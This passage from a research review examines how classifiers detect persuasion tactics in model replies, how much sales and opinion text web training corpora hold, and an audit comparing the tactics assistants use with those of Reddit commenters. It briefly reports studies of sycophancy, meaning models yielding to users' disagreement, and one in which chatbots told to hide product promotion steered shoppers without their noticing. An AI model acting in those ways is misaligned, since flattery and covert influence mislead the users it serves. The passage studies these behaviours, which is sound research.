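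The third kind of classifier, a probe, uses a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Jaipersaud and colleagues ran conversations through a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, and took the activations $h$ from one of its layers. They then trained a simple formula to turn these numbers into probabilities:

$$P(\text{tactic}) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training sets $W$ and $b$, and it took only about 100 examples per class, which GPT-4o wrote. A probe is very fast once the activations exist, so researchers can apply it after every word to see where in a conversation a tactic appears. The activations can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text, so probes also work on the output of closed assistants.

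The tactic probe's accuracy is unclear. Because agreement with the human annotator was so low, Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the probe with another model, GPT-4.1 Nano. At most points in the conversations, the probe's average mix of tactics was closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than was the mix from prompting Llama directly. This shows that the two classifiers gave similar results, but it does not establish that the probe is accurate, because GPT-4.1 Nano's labels are also doubtful. It labeled the first three turns mainly as emotional appeals, though they were mostly greetings. The probe also has no class for "none of these", so it classifies even a greeting as a mix of three kinds of appeal.

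### How the spontaneous persuasion audit tested its classifier

Poungpeth and colleagues compared their classifier with labels from two experts, who independently labelled 53 model replies and 65 Reddit comments, then discussed their disagreements. On the replies, kappa was 0.597 as a macro average and 0.847 as a micro average. On the comments, the macro average was 0.906 and the micro average was 0.912.

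The gap between the two figures for replies suggests that the experts agreed well on common tactics and much less on some rare ones, which the micro average hides. The macro average gives a tactic that occurs once in 53 replies as much weight as one that occurs in most of them, even though a single disagreement can move the rare tactic's kappa from 1 to 0. The paper presents these kappas as the outcome of the discussion, so experts working alone might agree less.

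The researchers then tried three models, each with two kinds of prompt and three randomness settings. In early trials, GPT-5 mini assigned more tactics than the experts had, and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned fewer. The researchers therefore changed the prompt to request up to three tactics per text, and counted a tactic as present if either expert had marked it. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best. Its accuracy@3 was 98.1% on the replies and 73.3% on the comments, and its precision@3 was 58.3% and 60.8%. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best of 18 combinations on the same texts they used to calculate the scores.

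Accuracy@3 normally counts a text as a success if at least one of the three labels is right, and the 98.1% score fits 52 successes out of 53. This is an easy test for model replies because logical appeals are so common in them that a program that labeled every reply a logical appeal would probably score nearly 70%. Wrong labels that come with a right one also don't lower the score.

Precision@3 penalizes wrong labels. A score of 58.3% means that roughly four in ten of the classifier's labels matched neither expert's. Some versions of the measure divide by three even when the classifier gives fewer labels, which would understate its precision. Accepting either expert's label raises the score.

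Neither score measures how many tactics the classifier missed. The invented reply about the dentist contained seven of the 40 techniques, and a classifier limited to three labels would find at most three of the seven, or 43%. The audit's rates are therefore closer to how often a tactic was among the three most prominent in a turn than how often it was used. An assistant that explains a lot may appear to use few other tactics because its explanations use up the available labels.

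The scores also don't measure how often the classifier correctly finds no tactic in a text. The published prompt allows an empty answer, but none of its three worked examples is empty. Two list three tactics and the other lists one. All three examples are replies about smoking, and they label tactics broadly. In one, "Yes, death due to smoking is tragically common" counts as an appeal to confirmation bias. In another, an explanation of how nicotine patches work counts as a logical appeal. These examples may partly explain why the classifier found a tactic in almost every model turn, but they can't be the whole explanation, since it found none in more than a third of the human comments.

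The experts labelled too few texts to test the classifier on each tactic separately. If a tactic occurs in 2% of replies, a sample of 53 will contain about one instance, and with only one instance, the classifier's measured recall for that tactic can only be 0% or 100%.

### Accuracy varies by tactic

Larger samples show how much accuracy differs between tactics. The Slavic corpus contains 7,412 labelled passages, covering 25 tactics, from 222 documents in Bulgarian, Polish and Russian. Loaded language is the most common tactic, with 1,110 instances, and false equivalence the least common, with 74. Piskorski and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each language to label sentences. The table gives some of their Polish results.

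| Tactic | Training sentences | Test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 294 | 44 | 0.59 |
| Appeal to values | 176 | 19 | 0.61 |
| Repetition | 176 | 45 | 0.21 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 75 | 21 | 0.09 |
| Appeal to authority | 71 | 12 | 0.61 |
| False equivalence | 34 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Whataboutism | 16 | 3 | 0.00 |

The macro F1 across all 25 tactics was 0.23 for Polish, 0.24 for Bulgarian and 0.07 for Russian, which had about a third as much training text. The model mostly did badly on tactics with few examples. But it scored as well on appeals to authority as on appeals to values, with fewer than half as many training sentences for authority. This may be because appeals to authority tend to name an expert or an institution. The model scored poorly on repetition despite plenty of examples, probably because a sentence on its own doesn't show what the speaker said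 earlier. A simpler program that classified the marked passages instead of whole sentences scored 0.59 on repetition in Polish.

Piskorski and colleagues tested five prompted models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on just the six broad groups that the tactics belong to. The models still made many errors, with micro F1 scores from 0.25 to 0.40. They were better at recognising attacks on reputation and manipulative wording than at recognising distraction or calls to action.

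These scores come from older, mostly small models tested on political argument, so they don't give the error rates of a current model labelling advice in English. They also show why a single score for a whole list of tactics is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Persuasion written by models

The Slavic corpus contains only text written by people, and classifiers may perform differently on text written by language models. Modzelewski and colleagues tested this with Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 model-written texts in six languages. They started with persuasive passages from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and a Reddit debating forum. Four models then paraphrased each passage, rewrote it to persuade more subtly or more strongly, or wrote a new persuasive text from a neutral one-sentence summary. Four prompted classifiers labeled each text as containing persuasion or not,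 without identifying the tactic.

For English, paraphrasing made almost no difference to F1. Compared with the human originals, F1 was about 5% higher for the strengthened versions and 10% higher for the newly written texts, but about 20% lower for the subtle versions. The size of the drop depended on the classifier. On the news passages, GPT-4.1 mini's F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.40, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The other five languages showed the same pattern. Persuasion written by models is therefore not harder to detect in general, but it can be much harder when a model is told to make it subtle.

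The test's design affects how far this result applies to assistants. Modzelewski and colleagues told the classifiers to be "very conservative" and to answer no when unsure, which probably made the drop for subtle texts larger. They also used the same human-written passages as the non-persuasive half of every test, so the results don't show how often a classifier mistakes ordinary model prose for persuasion. That error would inflate a count of spontaneous persuasion the most.

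Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that always answered yes would have 50% precision and perfect recall, for an F1 of 0.67. On human-written passages from the debating forum, none of the four classifiers scored meaningfully higher than that.

Subtle persuasion can still work on readers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots promote certain books to shoppers. When the researchers told the chatbots to hide the promotion, shoppers' accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%. Yet 40.7% of these shoppers chose a promoted book, compared with 22.4% of people using an ordinary search page. An audit that relies on a classifier could miss this kind of influence.

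### Correcting a misread rate

If researchers know how often a classifier errs, they can estimate a tactic's true rate from the rate they observe. They need its sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, which is the share of texts without the tactic that it correctly leaves unflagged. Flags come from two sources: texts that have the tactic and texts that don't. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes this as an equation, which in words is:

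observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a classifier flags guilt appeals in 10% of replies, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. These numbers are invented, but that sensitivity and specificity would be good for this task. The true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In a sample of 1,500 replies, 100 would contain a guilt appeal, and the classifier would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 5% of the other 1,400, which is 70 replies, so about 47% of its 150 flags would be false.

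The same classifier does much better on a common tactic and much worse on a rare one:

| Replies with the tactic, out of 1,500 | Correct flags | False flags | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (60%) | 720 | 30 | 50% | 4% |
| 100 (6.7%) | 80 | 70 | 10% | 47% |
| 15 (1%) | 12 | 74 | 5.7% | 86% |
| 0 | 0 | 75 | 5% | 100% |

The error is worst for rare tactics because almost every text lacks them, which gives the classifier many more chances to raise a false alarm than to find a real case. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the rate at which the bias changes direction, which is 20% for this classifier. The observed rate is too high for tactics rarer than that and too low for more common ones. A report based on raw flags would therefore make an assistant's use of different tactics look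 more even than it is, and might list threats at 5% for an assistant that never makes any.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates that go into it. If the specificity in the first example were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall from 6.7% to 4.1%, and at 0.97 it would rise to 9.1%. Even with 200 labelled replies that lack the tactic, the specificity would be uncertain by about three percentage points either way. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-labelled texts are enough to estimate a rate to within a range of ten percentage points. That is precise enough for logical appeals, but not for telling whether a tactic's true rate is 1% or 5%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then labelling more texts either with or without the feature, depending on which group contributes more to the uncertainty.

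*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate becomes unstable when a classifier is so weak that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The formula can also give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The classifier's specificity was 0.968, so it would be expected to label 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar. Where the observed rate was below 3.2%, the researchers set the estimate to zero.

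A low observed rate doesn't always mean the true rate is low, either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in customer transaction systems, and concluded that a near-zero rate of flags from such a judge is almost no evidence of the true rate. It also warns that a sensitivity measured on kinds of defect doesn't apply to a rate measured on turns. Likewise, a researcher can't use error rates for sentences to correct a count of conversations.

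The correction still works if a tactic is more common in the new texts than in the labelled sample, but it assumes that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The Persuaficial results show that sensitivity can fall sharply when the writing style changes. This is especially a problem when comparing text written by people with text written by models. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for both, the false alarms would mostly cancel out, and the classifier in the example would show 75% of the true difference. If they differ, some of the apparent difference in tactics comes from the classifier.

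The published scores for the spontaneous persuasion audit aren't enough to correct its rates, because accuracy@3 and precision@3 don't give the sensitivity or specificity for any single tactic. A larger random sample of labelled replies would provide both for the most common tactics. For rare tactics, researchers would also have to search for examples, because a random sample would need about 5,000 replies to contain 50 instances of a tactic that occurs in 1% of them.

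## How much persuasive text the training web contains

Counting the tactics in a model's replies, however accurately, doesn't show where the model learned them. If it learned them from web text, the amount and kind of persuasion on the web matter. Researchers don't seem to have counted tactics across any large training corpus, but they have sorted several corpora by register, or type of text, such as shop pages, news reports and song lyrics. The results give a rough idea of where most of the sales talk and argument is.

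### Sorting web pages by register

Software that sorts pages by register learns from pages that people have labelled. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes one collection of labelled pages, the Corpus of Online Registers of English, which has nearly 50,000 texts from the open web. Its eight main registers are narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken. "Informational persuasion" mostly means advertisements and commercial sites.

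In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used a classifier based on a multilingual version of this collection, with a ninth register for machine-translated text. The classifier scores each page on every register. A page gets every label that scores above 0.4, so it can have several labels or none.

They applied these labels to the English part of HPLT v2, a public corpus. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes how the corpus was built from 4.5 petabytes of archived web pages, mostly saved between 2012 and 2022. Chat assistants can therefore have written very little of its advertising. The software used to build the corpus kept the main text of each page and dropped menus, tables and reader comments. This probably removed many of the deceptive designs on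 shopping sites, such as countdown timers, unless the main text repeated their message.

| Register | Typical content | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, religious sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Discussion forums | 314 |
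| Machine translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

The nine counts total about 2.85 trillion tokens, with 15% in the commercial register and 15% in opinion. These shares are rough because labels can overlap and some pages have none. One narrower category, descriptions of a thing or a person, even has more tokens (781 billion) than informational description, the register it belongs to (695 billion).

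Register counts also don't measure how often pages use persuasion tactics. A shop page that gives a table's price and dimensions is commercial text but may contain no tactic, while a news report that quotes an epidemiologist contains an expert endorsement. To estimate tactic counts from register counts, a researcher would have to label the tactics in a sample of pages from each register and correct for the classifier's errors.

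Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, avoided the overlap by giving each page only one of 24 formats. In their sample of 200 billion tokens, product pages made up 11.5% of the text, and spam and short advertisements another 2.2%. The total of 13.7% is close to the commercial share of HPLT v2, so perhaps a seventh of English web text is meant to sell something. The categories don't match exactly, though. Wettig and colleagues count university course descriptions as product pages, but put press releases and companies' "About" pages in other categories.

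Much of the web's persuasion is non-commercial. Essays, editorials and similar non-fiction made up 6.6% of the same sample, user reviews 1.9% and personal blogs 22.9%. A blogger who argues for a vegan diet may use as many tactics as a shop, but probably uses more testimonials and appeals to values and fewer claims that stock is running out.

The mix also depends on the language and on how people collect the pages. In *HPLT 3.0*, a larger successor to HPLT v2, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) found that narrative is the most common register in most languages, but that commercial text equals or exceeds it in the larger European languages, largely because of descriptions written to sell something. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) compared a general crawl of British websites with a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.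 The Reddit collection leaned towards argument, while the British crawl had considerably more promotional text, probably because people rarely upvote advertisements.

### Learning when to use a tactic

Because a model learns the register in which a phrase occurs, a corpus can teach it when to use a tactic as well as how to word it. If each possible continuation of a prompt belongs to one register, the chance that it contains a tactic is

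$$P(\text{tactic} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{registers}} P(\text{register} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{tactic} \mid \text{register}, \text{prompt}).$$

For each register, the equation multiplies the chance that the model continues in that register by how often the tactic appears there, then adds up the results. It follows from the rules of probability and doesn't require the model to choose a register as a separate step.

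As an invented example, suppose that 20% of commercial pages and 1% of other texts contain a scarcity claim, such as "only two left in stock". A prompt that begins "Handmade oak desk, free delivery" might make a commercial continuation 90% likely. The chance of a scarcity claim is then 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 18.1%. A question about how to choose a desk for a small room might make a commercial continuation only 5% likely, which lowers the chance to 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.95%. About half of those scarcity claims would still come from commercial continuations.

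Later training could reduce scarcity claims by making the model less likely to write commercial text when someone asks for advice, or by making its commercial text less pushy. A test that used only advice questions might fail to distinguish these changes, because both would lower the number of scarcity claims.

### One model per register

Myntti and colleagues used their register labels to find out what each kind of text contributes to a model's abilities. They trained models that differed only in their training text, each with 1.71 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on up to 100 billion tokens. They trained one on each of the nine main registers, two narrower categories, and one hybrid of instructions and information, plus a comparison model on a random sample of the whole corpus. They used a version of HPLT v2 with duplicates removed but no further cleaning,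 because cleaning might have removed more of some registers than others.

Myntti and colleagues then gave every model nine standard tests of sentence completion, common sense, science questions and general knowledge. The model trained on the whole mixture averaged 45.7%. The opinion model averaged 44.7%, which they rank as fourth best and call surprising. The commercial model averaged 39.3%, ahead of only the machine-translation and lyrical models, and did worse than random guessing on the harder set of science questions.

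Opinion also helped when mixed with other text. A model trained on a mixture of instructions and descriptions scored 46.6%. When the researchers made opinion a quarter of that mixture and kept the total amount of text the same, the score rose to 47.5%, the highest in the study. They trained only one model on each mixture, so some of this gain could be chance.

None of the tests measured persuasion tactics. A model trained only on advertisements presumably writes like an advertisement, but the researchers scored its answers to test questions, not its prose. The results still matter because developers often choose training text by its effect on tests like these. A developer who followed the results would keep opinion and cut commercial pages. The remaining text would probably have fewer scarcity claims and a higher proportion of the arguments and moral appeals that columnists and preachers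 use.

### What quality filters remove

Quality filters already change the mix in this direction. Wettig and colleagues measured the effect of two filters that each selected the 30 billion top-scoring tokens from the same 200 billion. FineWeb-Edu is a small model that rates a page's educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores pages by their resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

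| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam and short advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Essays, editorials and similar | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu reduces the combined share of product pages and advertisements from 13.7% of the text to 4.6%, and filtering with DCLM-fasttext reduces it to 4.2%. Since each filter discards 85% of the text, only about 5% of the original sales text survives. The share of essays and editorials roughly doubles. The two filters have opposite effects on comment sections, where people often argue.

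These figures don't measure how often tactics appear in the pages that remain after filtering. FineWeb-Edu might keep a detailed buying guide to mattresses and drop a page that mostly repeats "buy now". Scarcity claims would then fall further than the share of product pages. DCLM-fasttext favours pages that resemble a chatbot's conversations, so it may select for tactics that chatbots already use, such as patient explanation and reassurance.

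Other ways of choosing text can reduce the share of opinion writing. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mixture of formats that would give the best results on two tests. The mixture they found raised tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3% of the text and lowered essays and editorials to 4.5%.

Removing most of the sales text from training data leaves most of a model's scarcity claims in place, as the invented rates from the desk example illustrate. The calculation assumes that the model infers a prompt's register from its wording and from how common each register is in training. If the commercial share falls from 13.7% to 4.6%, the odds that any given prompt leads to commercial text fall by about 70%. For the oak desk prompt, the odds fall from 9:1 to about 2.7:1, so commercial text is still 73% likely. The chance of a scarcity claim drops only from 18.1% to 14.9%, because the prompt so clearly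 comes from a shop. For the advice question, it drops from about 2% to 1.3%. On these assumptions, filtering reduces scarcity claims proportionally more in ordinary advice than in sales copy.

Plenty of sales text also remains in training data. If it made up 4.2% of a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of the one used to train the largest Olmo 3 models, it would amount to about 250 billion tokens. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) built a labelling model that rates commercial bias on a five-point scale. They ran it on 10,000 documents from each quality tier of Nemotron-CC, another large web corpus, and found pages of heavy or pure marketing even in the tier labelled "high". A single quality score can miss these pages because a sales page can be well written and informative. Idahl and colleagues tested their labels against another model's rather than people's, and they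 haven't yet tested whether filtering by commercial bias changes what a model does.

Some sales talk also appears in pages that are mainly about something else, such as a news article that ends with a subscription offer. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) had GPT-4o mini label every line of 20,000 documents from FineWeb, an already filtered corpus. The model labelled about 2.2% of the 328,472 lines as promotional or spam. The true share of sales talk may be higher, because the prompt asked for low-quality lines and the model could have labelled a fluent pitch as clean. Filtering by line can remove such material and keep the rest of the article, but it takes much more computing than filtering whole pages.

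Developers who are short of data might also filter less, which would expose their models to more sales text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that the recipe for DCLM-Baseline, a widely studied corpus, keeps only 2.1% of the original pool. The same paper finds that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text.

### Tracing a tactic to pretraining

Researchers could check whether a model learned a tactic from its pretraining text by retraining it without a particular register, testing copies saved during pretraining, or tracing particular outputs to training documents. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done any of this for persuasion tactics or sales language. The closest work is on sycophancy, which includes flattering users and giving way to their opinions.

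A researcher could test the effect of commercial text by training one model on a normal mixture and another on the same mixture with the commercial pages replaced by an equal amount of other text. Both models would then continue the same openings of advice columns and shop pages. If scarcity claims were much rarer in the second model's text, the commercial pages would be a cause of them. Repeating each training run would show how much of the difference was due to chance. Myntti and colleagues have already trained models on mixtures with and without opinion, which is much of the work needed to test opinion text, but someone would still have to collect the models' writing and label its tactics.

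Testing saved copies takes less compute because it needs no new training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 copies from 30 series of open models, including 504 saved during pretraining. In one test, the user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and asks if this was wrong. The researchers write the assistant's first verdict themselves. The user then either disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The difference between the two conditions shows how far disagreement moves the model toward the user's view.

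The results suggest that midtraining, which includes instruction data, can contribute substantially to a base model's behaviour. At the end of the first stage of pretraining, disagreement made Olmo 3 7B about 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. This rose to 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining. Disagreement had little effect on Apertus 8B's verdicts until fine-tuning, but it affected K2-Horizon 3.7B's from the earliest available checkpoint.

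In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) added a claim about the answer to multiple-choice questions and varied who made it. Every base model they tested gave more weight to a professor than to a source described as usually wrong. Base models have therefore learned that an expert's word makes an answer more likely, and expert endorsement relies on this connection as a persuasion tactic. However, the experiment measured how models respond to experts, not whether they cite experts when trying to convince someone else.

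The two studies partly disagree about base models. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their answer when the user simply objected, while Huang and Cai found that most model series already switched answers before post-training. The studies used different models and test formats, which could explain the disagreement. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer, whereas Yao and colleagues let the model give its own. Test format would also affect a study of persuasion tactics, because what a base model writes depends heavily on the text it is given to continue.

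Researchers can also look for a trait inside a model before it is obvious in the output. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that activation patterns corresponding to traits such as sycophancy appear very early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 and Apertus. The paper leaves open which parts of the training data produce these patterns.

Attribution starts from an output and works back to the documents that may have contributed to it. One common method, the influence function, estimates how training on a document $d$ changes the chance of an output $y$:

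$$\text{influence}(d, y) = \nabla L(y)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(d).$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, and each $\nabla L$ describes how the error on one text would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. A high score means the parameter changes that help the model predict the document also make the output more likely. The matrix $H$ adjusts for how the parameters interact. It is far too large to calculate exactly for a modern model, so researchers approximate it.

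Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these approximations by retraining small models on controlled sets of text. On average, the documents that scored as influential were relevant to the output, but they didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. Tracing "only two left in stock" this way might return pages about similar desks that never mention stock. A researcher would have to read the documents, or label their tactics, before drawing a conclusion.

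A simpler approach scores training examples by how closely they match a trait's activation pattern. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) did this for sycophancy, using data from the later stages of training. The response pairs used for preference training were not consistently more sycophantic than the fine-tuning examples, even though many people assume that preferences cause sycophancy. Researchers could use the same approach to search pretraining documents for a pattern linked to scarcity or guilt appeals.

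Even a close match shows only that a document resembles the behaviour. To establish that the document caused it, researchers would also need a retraining experiment like the one Nadkarni and colleagues ran.

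## Tactics in everyday advice conversations

Nobody has yet run that experiment for persuasion tactics, so most of the evidence comes from the answers of finished models. The main study of tactics that models use without being asked is the 2026 audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, which compared five models with people on Reddit.

### How the audit worked

The researchers took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four forums: r/mentalhealth, r/politics, r/AskMarketing and r/explainlikeimfive (where people ask for simple explanations). They turned each of the 40 posts into a one-sentence question that could open a conversation with an assistant. One question was whether anyone else puts off sleep to enjoy the quiet of the night, even though it makes them anxious about being tired.

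A language model played the user in one of 15 styles. In seven of them, the user asked questions, such as requests for facts or advice. In three the user expressed emotion, in two they corrected or argued with the assistant, and in three they offered an opinion, some information or a personal story. The conversation ended when the user seemed to have what they wanted.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 played the assistant. They had minimal instructions in half of the conversations and instructions to persuade in the other half. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions gave 6,000 conversations.

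As the human sample, the researchers collected up to ten of the most upvoted comments on each original post, 372 comments in all. A classifier then labelled the comments and the models' turns with up to three of the 40 techniques each.

### What models and people wrote

Although the models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 turns contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of the human comments. The models used 35 of the 40 techniques and the commenters used 27. Threats were the only technique that the commenters used and the models did not.

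The table shows where the two groups differed most. A dash means that Poungpeth and colleagues published only the difference. Some of the other rates were calculated by subtraction, using the difference between the groups.

| Tactic | Model turns | Human comments | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | +46.3 |
| Framing | 34.3% | 4.9% | +29.4 |
| Reflective thinking | 21.3% | 2.7% | +18.6 |
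| Evidence-based persuasion | – | – | +11.2 |
| Alliance building | – | – | +9.4 |
| Encouragement | 19.6% | 10.5% | +9.1 |
| Non-expert testimonial | – | – | −7.8 |
| Negative emotion appeal | – | – | −10.3 |

Framing means presenting something in a favourable or unfavourable light. One example in the classifier's instructions is telling a worried smoker "the good news" that quitting lowers the risk. Reflective thinking means prompting people to examine their reasons, for instance by asking a smoker what makes them want to quit now.

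People used more negative emotion and personal testimony than the models did, even though their comments contained fewer tactics overall. They also sometimes used time pressure and appeals to what others expect, which the models rarely or never used. Models and people gave compliments at about the same rate.

The models' tactics varied widely by topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of their turns about mental health. If each topic had a similar number of turns, the rate was about 8% across the other three topics. On the same assumption, logical appeals appeared in about 40% of mental health turns, compared with 76% to 82% for the other topics.

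The user's style made less difference. Compliments were 16.4 points more common when the user told a personal story, and statistics and other evidence were 11.8 points more common when the user asked for facts. But logical appeals were the most common tactic with every style. Poungpeth and colleagues report that the overall density of tactics hardly changed, but this finding is weaker than it seems because the limit of three labels leaves little room for density to rise.

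The mix of tactics varied by model. Compared with the average across models, Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more often and evidence 8.0 points more often. Qwen3 used appeals to positive emotion 11.1 points more often and affirmation 7.3 points more often. GPT-5 used framing 8.3 points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used reciprocity (echoing the user) 7.5 points more often.

### Measuring the distance from people

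To compare each model's whole mix of tactics with the human mix, Poungpeth and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Suppose $P_i$ is the share of a model's tactics that are of type $i$, $Q_i$ is the same share for people, and $M_i$ is the average of the two. Then

$$JSD(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}.$$

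The first sum measures how much the model's mix differs from the average mix, and the second does the same for people. The result is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no tactics in common. For example, suppose a model's tactics are 80% logical appeals and 20% personal stories, while people's are 40% and 60%. The average mix is 60% and 40%, and the divergence is about 0.12.

The researchers also calculated cosine similarity, another measure of how alike two mixes are, for which 1 means identical proportions.

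| Model | Jensen-Shannon divergence from people | Cosine similarity to people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.152 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.165 | 0.822 |
| GPT-5 | 0.191 | 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.192 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.217 | 0.770 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is furthest from people on both measures. Qwen3 is closest on the first and Claude Sonnet 4 on the second, so the audit's conclusion that Qwen3 most resembles people holds only on the first measure. The gaps between models ranked next to each other are small, and the audit reports no margins of error for them.

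It is hard to say whether 0.15 is a large divergence without a human baseline for tactics, such as the divergence between two groups of commenters. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for a different use of the same measure, comparing the words in student essays before and after revision. The divergence was mostly 0.2 to 0.3 when students revised their own essays, and averaged 0.48 when Claude Haiku revised them.

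### When models are told to persuade

In the other half of the conversations, the model had instructions to be persuasive and to convince the user that its answer was correct. Logical appeals rose by 8.4 points, to 77.4% of turns, and framing rose by 18.4 points, to about 53%. Reflective thinking fell from about 21% to 3.7%. Every model except Qwen3 increased its use of at least one tactic by more than 20 points.

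The fall in reflective questions makes sense, because asking what the user thinks does little to help defend an answer. But the instructions to persuade also described the model as an expert in simplifying complex information, and the minimal instructions did not, so some of the change could come from that role. A cleaner test would add only the request to persuade to the minimal instructions.

Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that research on maximising persuasion "bears little resemblance" to what happens in everyday conversations. Their figures only partly support this. Logical appeals and framing were the two most common tactics under both sets of instructions, and the clearest difference was in the questions.

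The list of tactics that researchers check for also affects which ones appear common when models are told to persuade. In *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), four judges looked for Cialdini's six principles in 517 messages that models had written to change someone's mind. They found social proof in 59% and authority in 45.6%, but scarcity in only 8.3%. Cialdini's principles don't include plain argument, so the study could not have found logic to be the most common tactic. Even its "baseline" instructions asked for arguments to change someone's mind, so its results are little help in judging how models persuade when nobody has asked them to.

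### Is the comparison with people fair?

For the audit's minimal instructions, the researchers showed the model the conversation so far and asked it to "generate the next response AI would make", rather than sending it the question directly. A model might therefore imitate a typical chatbot and give more reassurance and explanation than it normally would. The researchers preferred this set-up partly because it produced long, formal replies with bullet points, which they considered realistic. But a model that was imitating a chatbot well could produce the same kind of reply. Sending the same 40 questions directly to the models would show whether they normally respond this way.

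In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) gave four low-cost models only the text of 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, without asking them to act as an assistant or a commenter. The models still validated feelings and hedged much more than people did. Human comments used language that urged or permitted action about five times as often as validating language, while the models used validating language about four times as often as language about action. This suggests that the supportive, cautious style doesn't depend on asking for the next line from "AI". However, van Nuenen counted words and phrases from fixed lists and did not label persuasion tactics.

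The commenters in the audit also replied to the original posts, while the models answered rewritten questions. One post from r/politics was an angry headline demanding that Jared Kushner resign, which the researchers turned into a neutral question about whether the accusation was true. Readers are more likely to respond to the headline with outrage and to the question with an explanation. Similarly, people can answer "Anyone else?" by describing their own sleepless nights, which a model can't honestly do. Some of the extra negative emotion and testimony in the comments may therefore come from the posts.

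Length could explain much of the gap between 63.4% and nearly 100%, because a longer text has more chances to contain a tactic. Suppose model replies were four times as long as comments, and each comment-length stretch had the same 36.6% chance of containing no tactic. Then $1 - 0.366^4$, or 98.2%, of replies would contain at least one tactic, even if models and people used tactics at the same rate per word. The audit doesn't report how long the texts were. Length can't easily explain why models used less negative emotion and testimony, though the limit of three labels may have left some of these tactics unlabeled where explanations were labeled instead.

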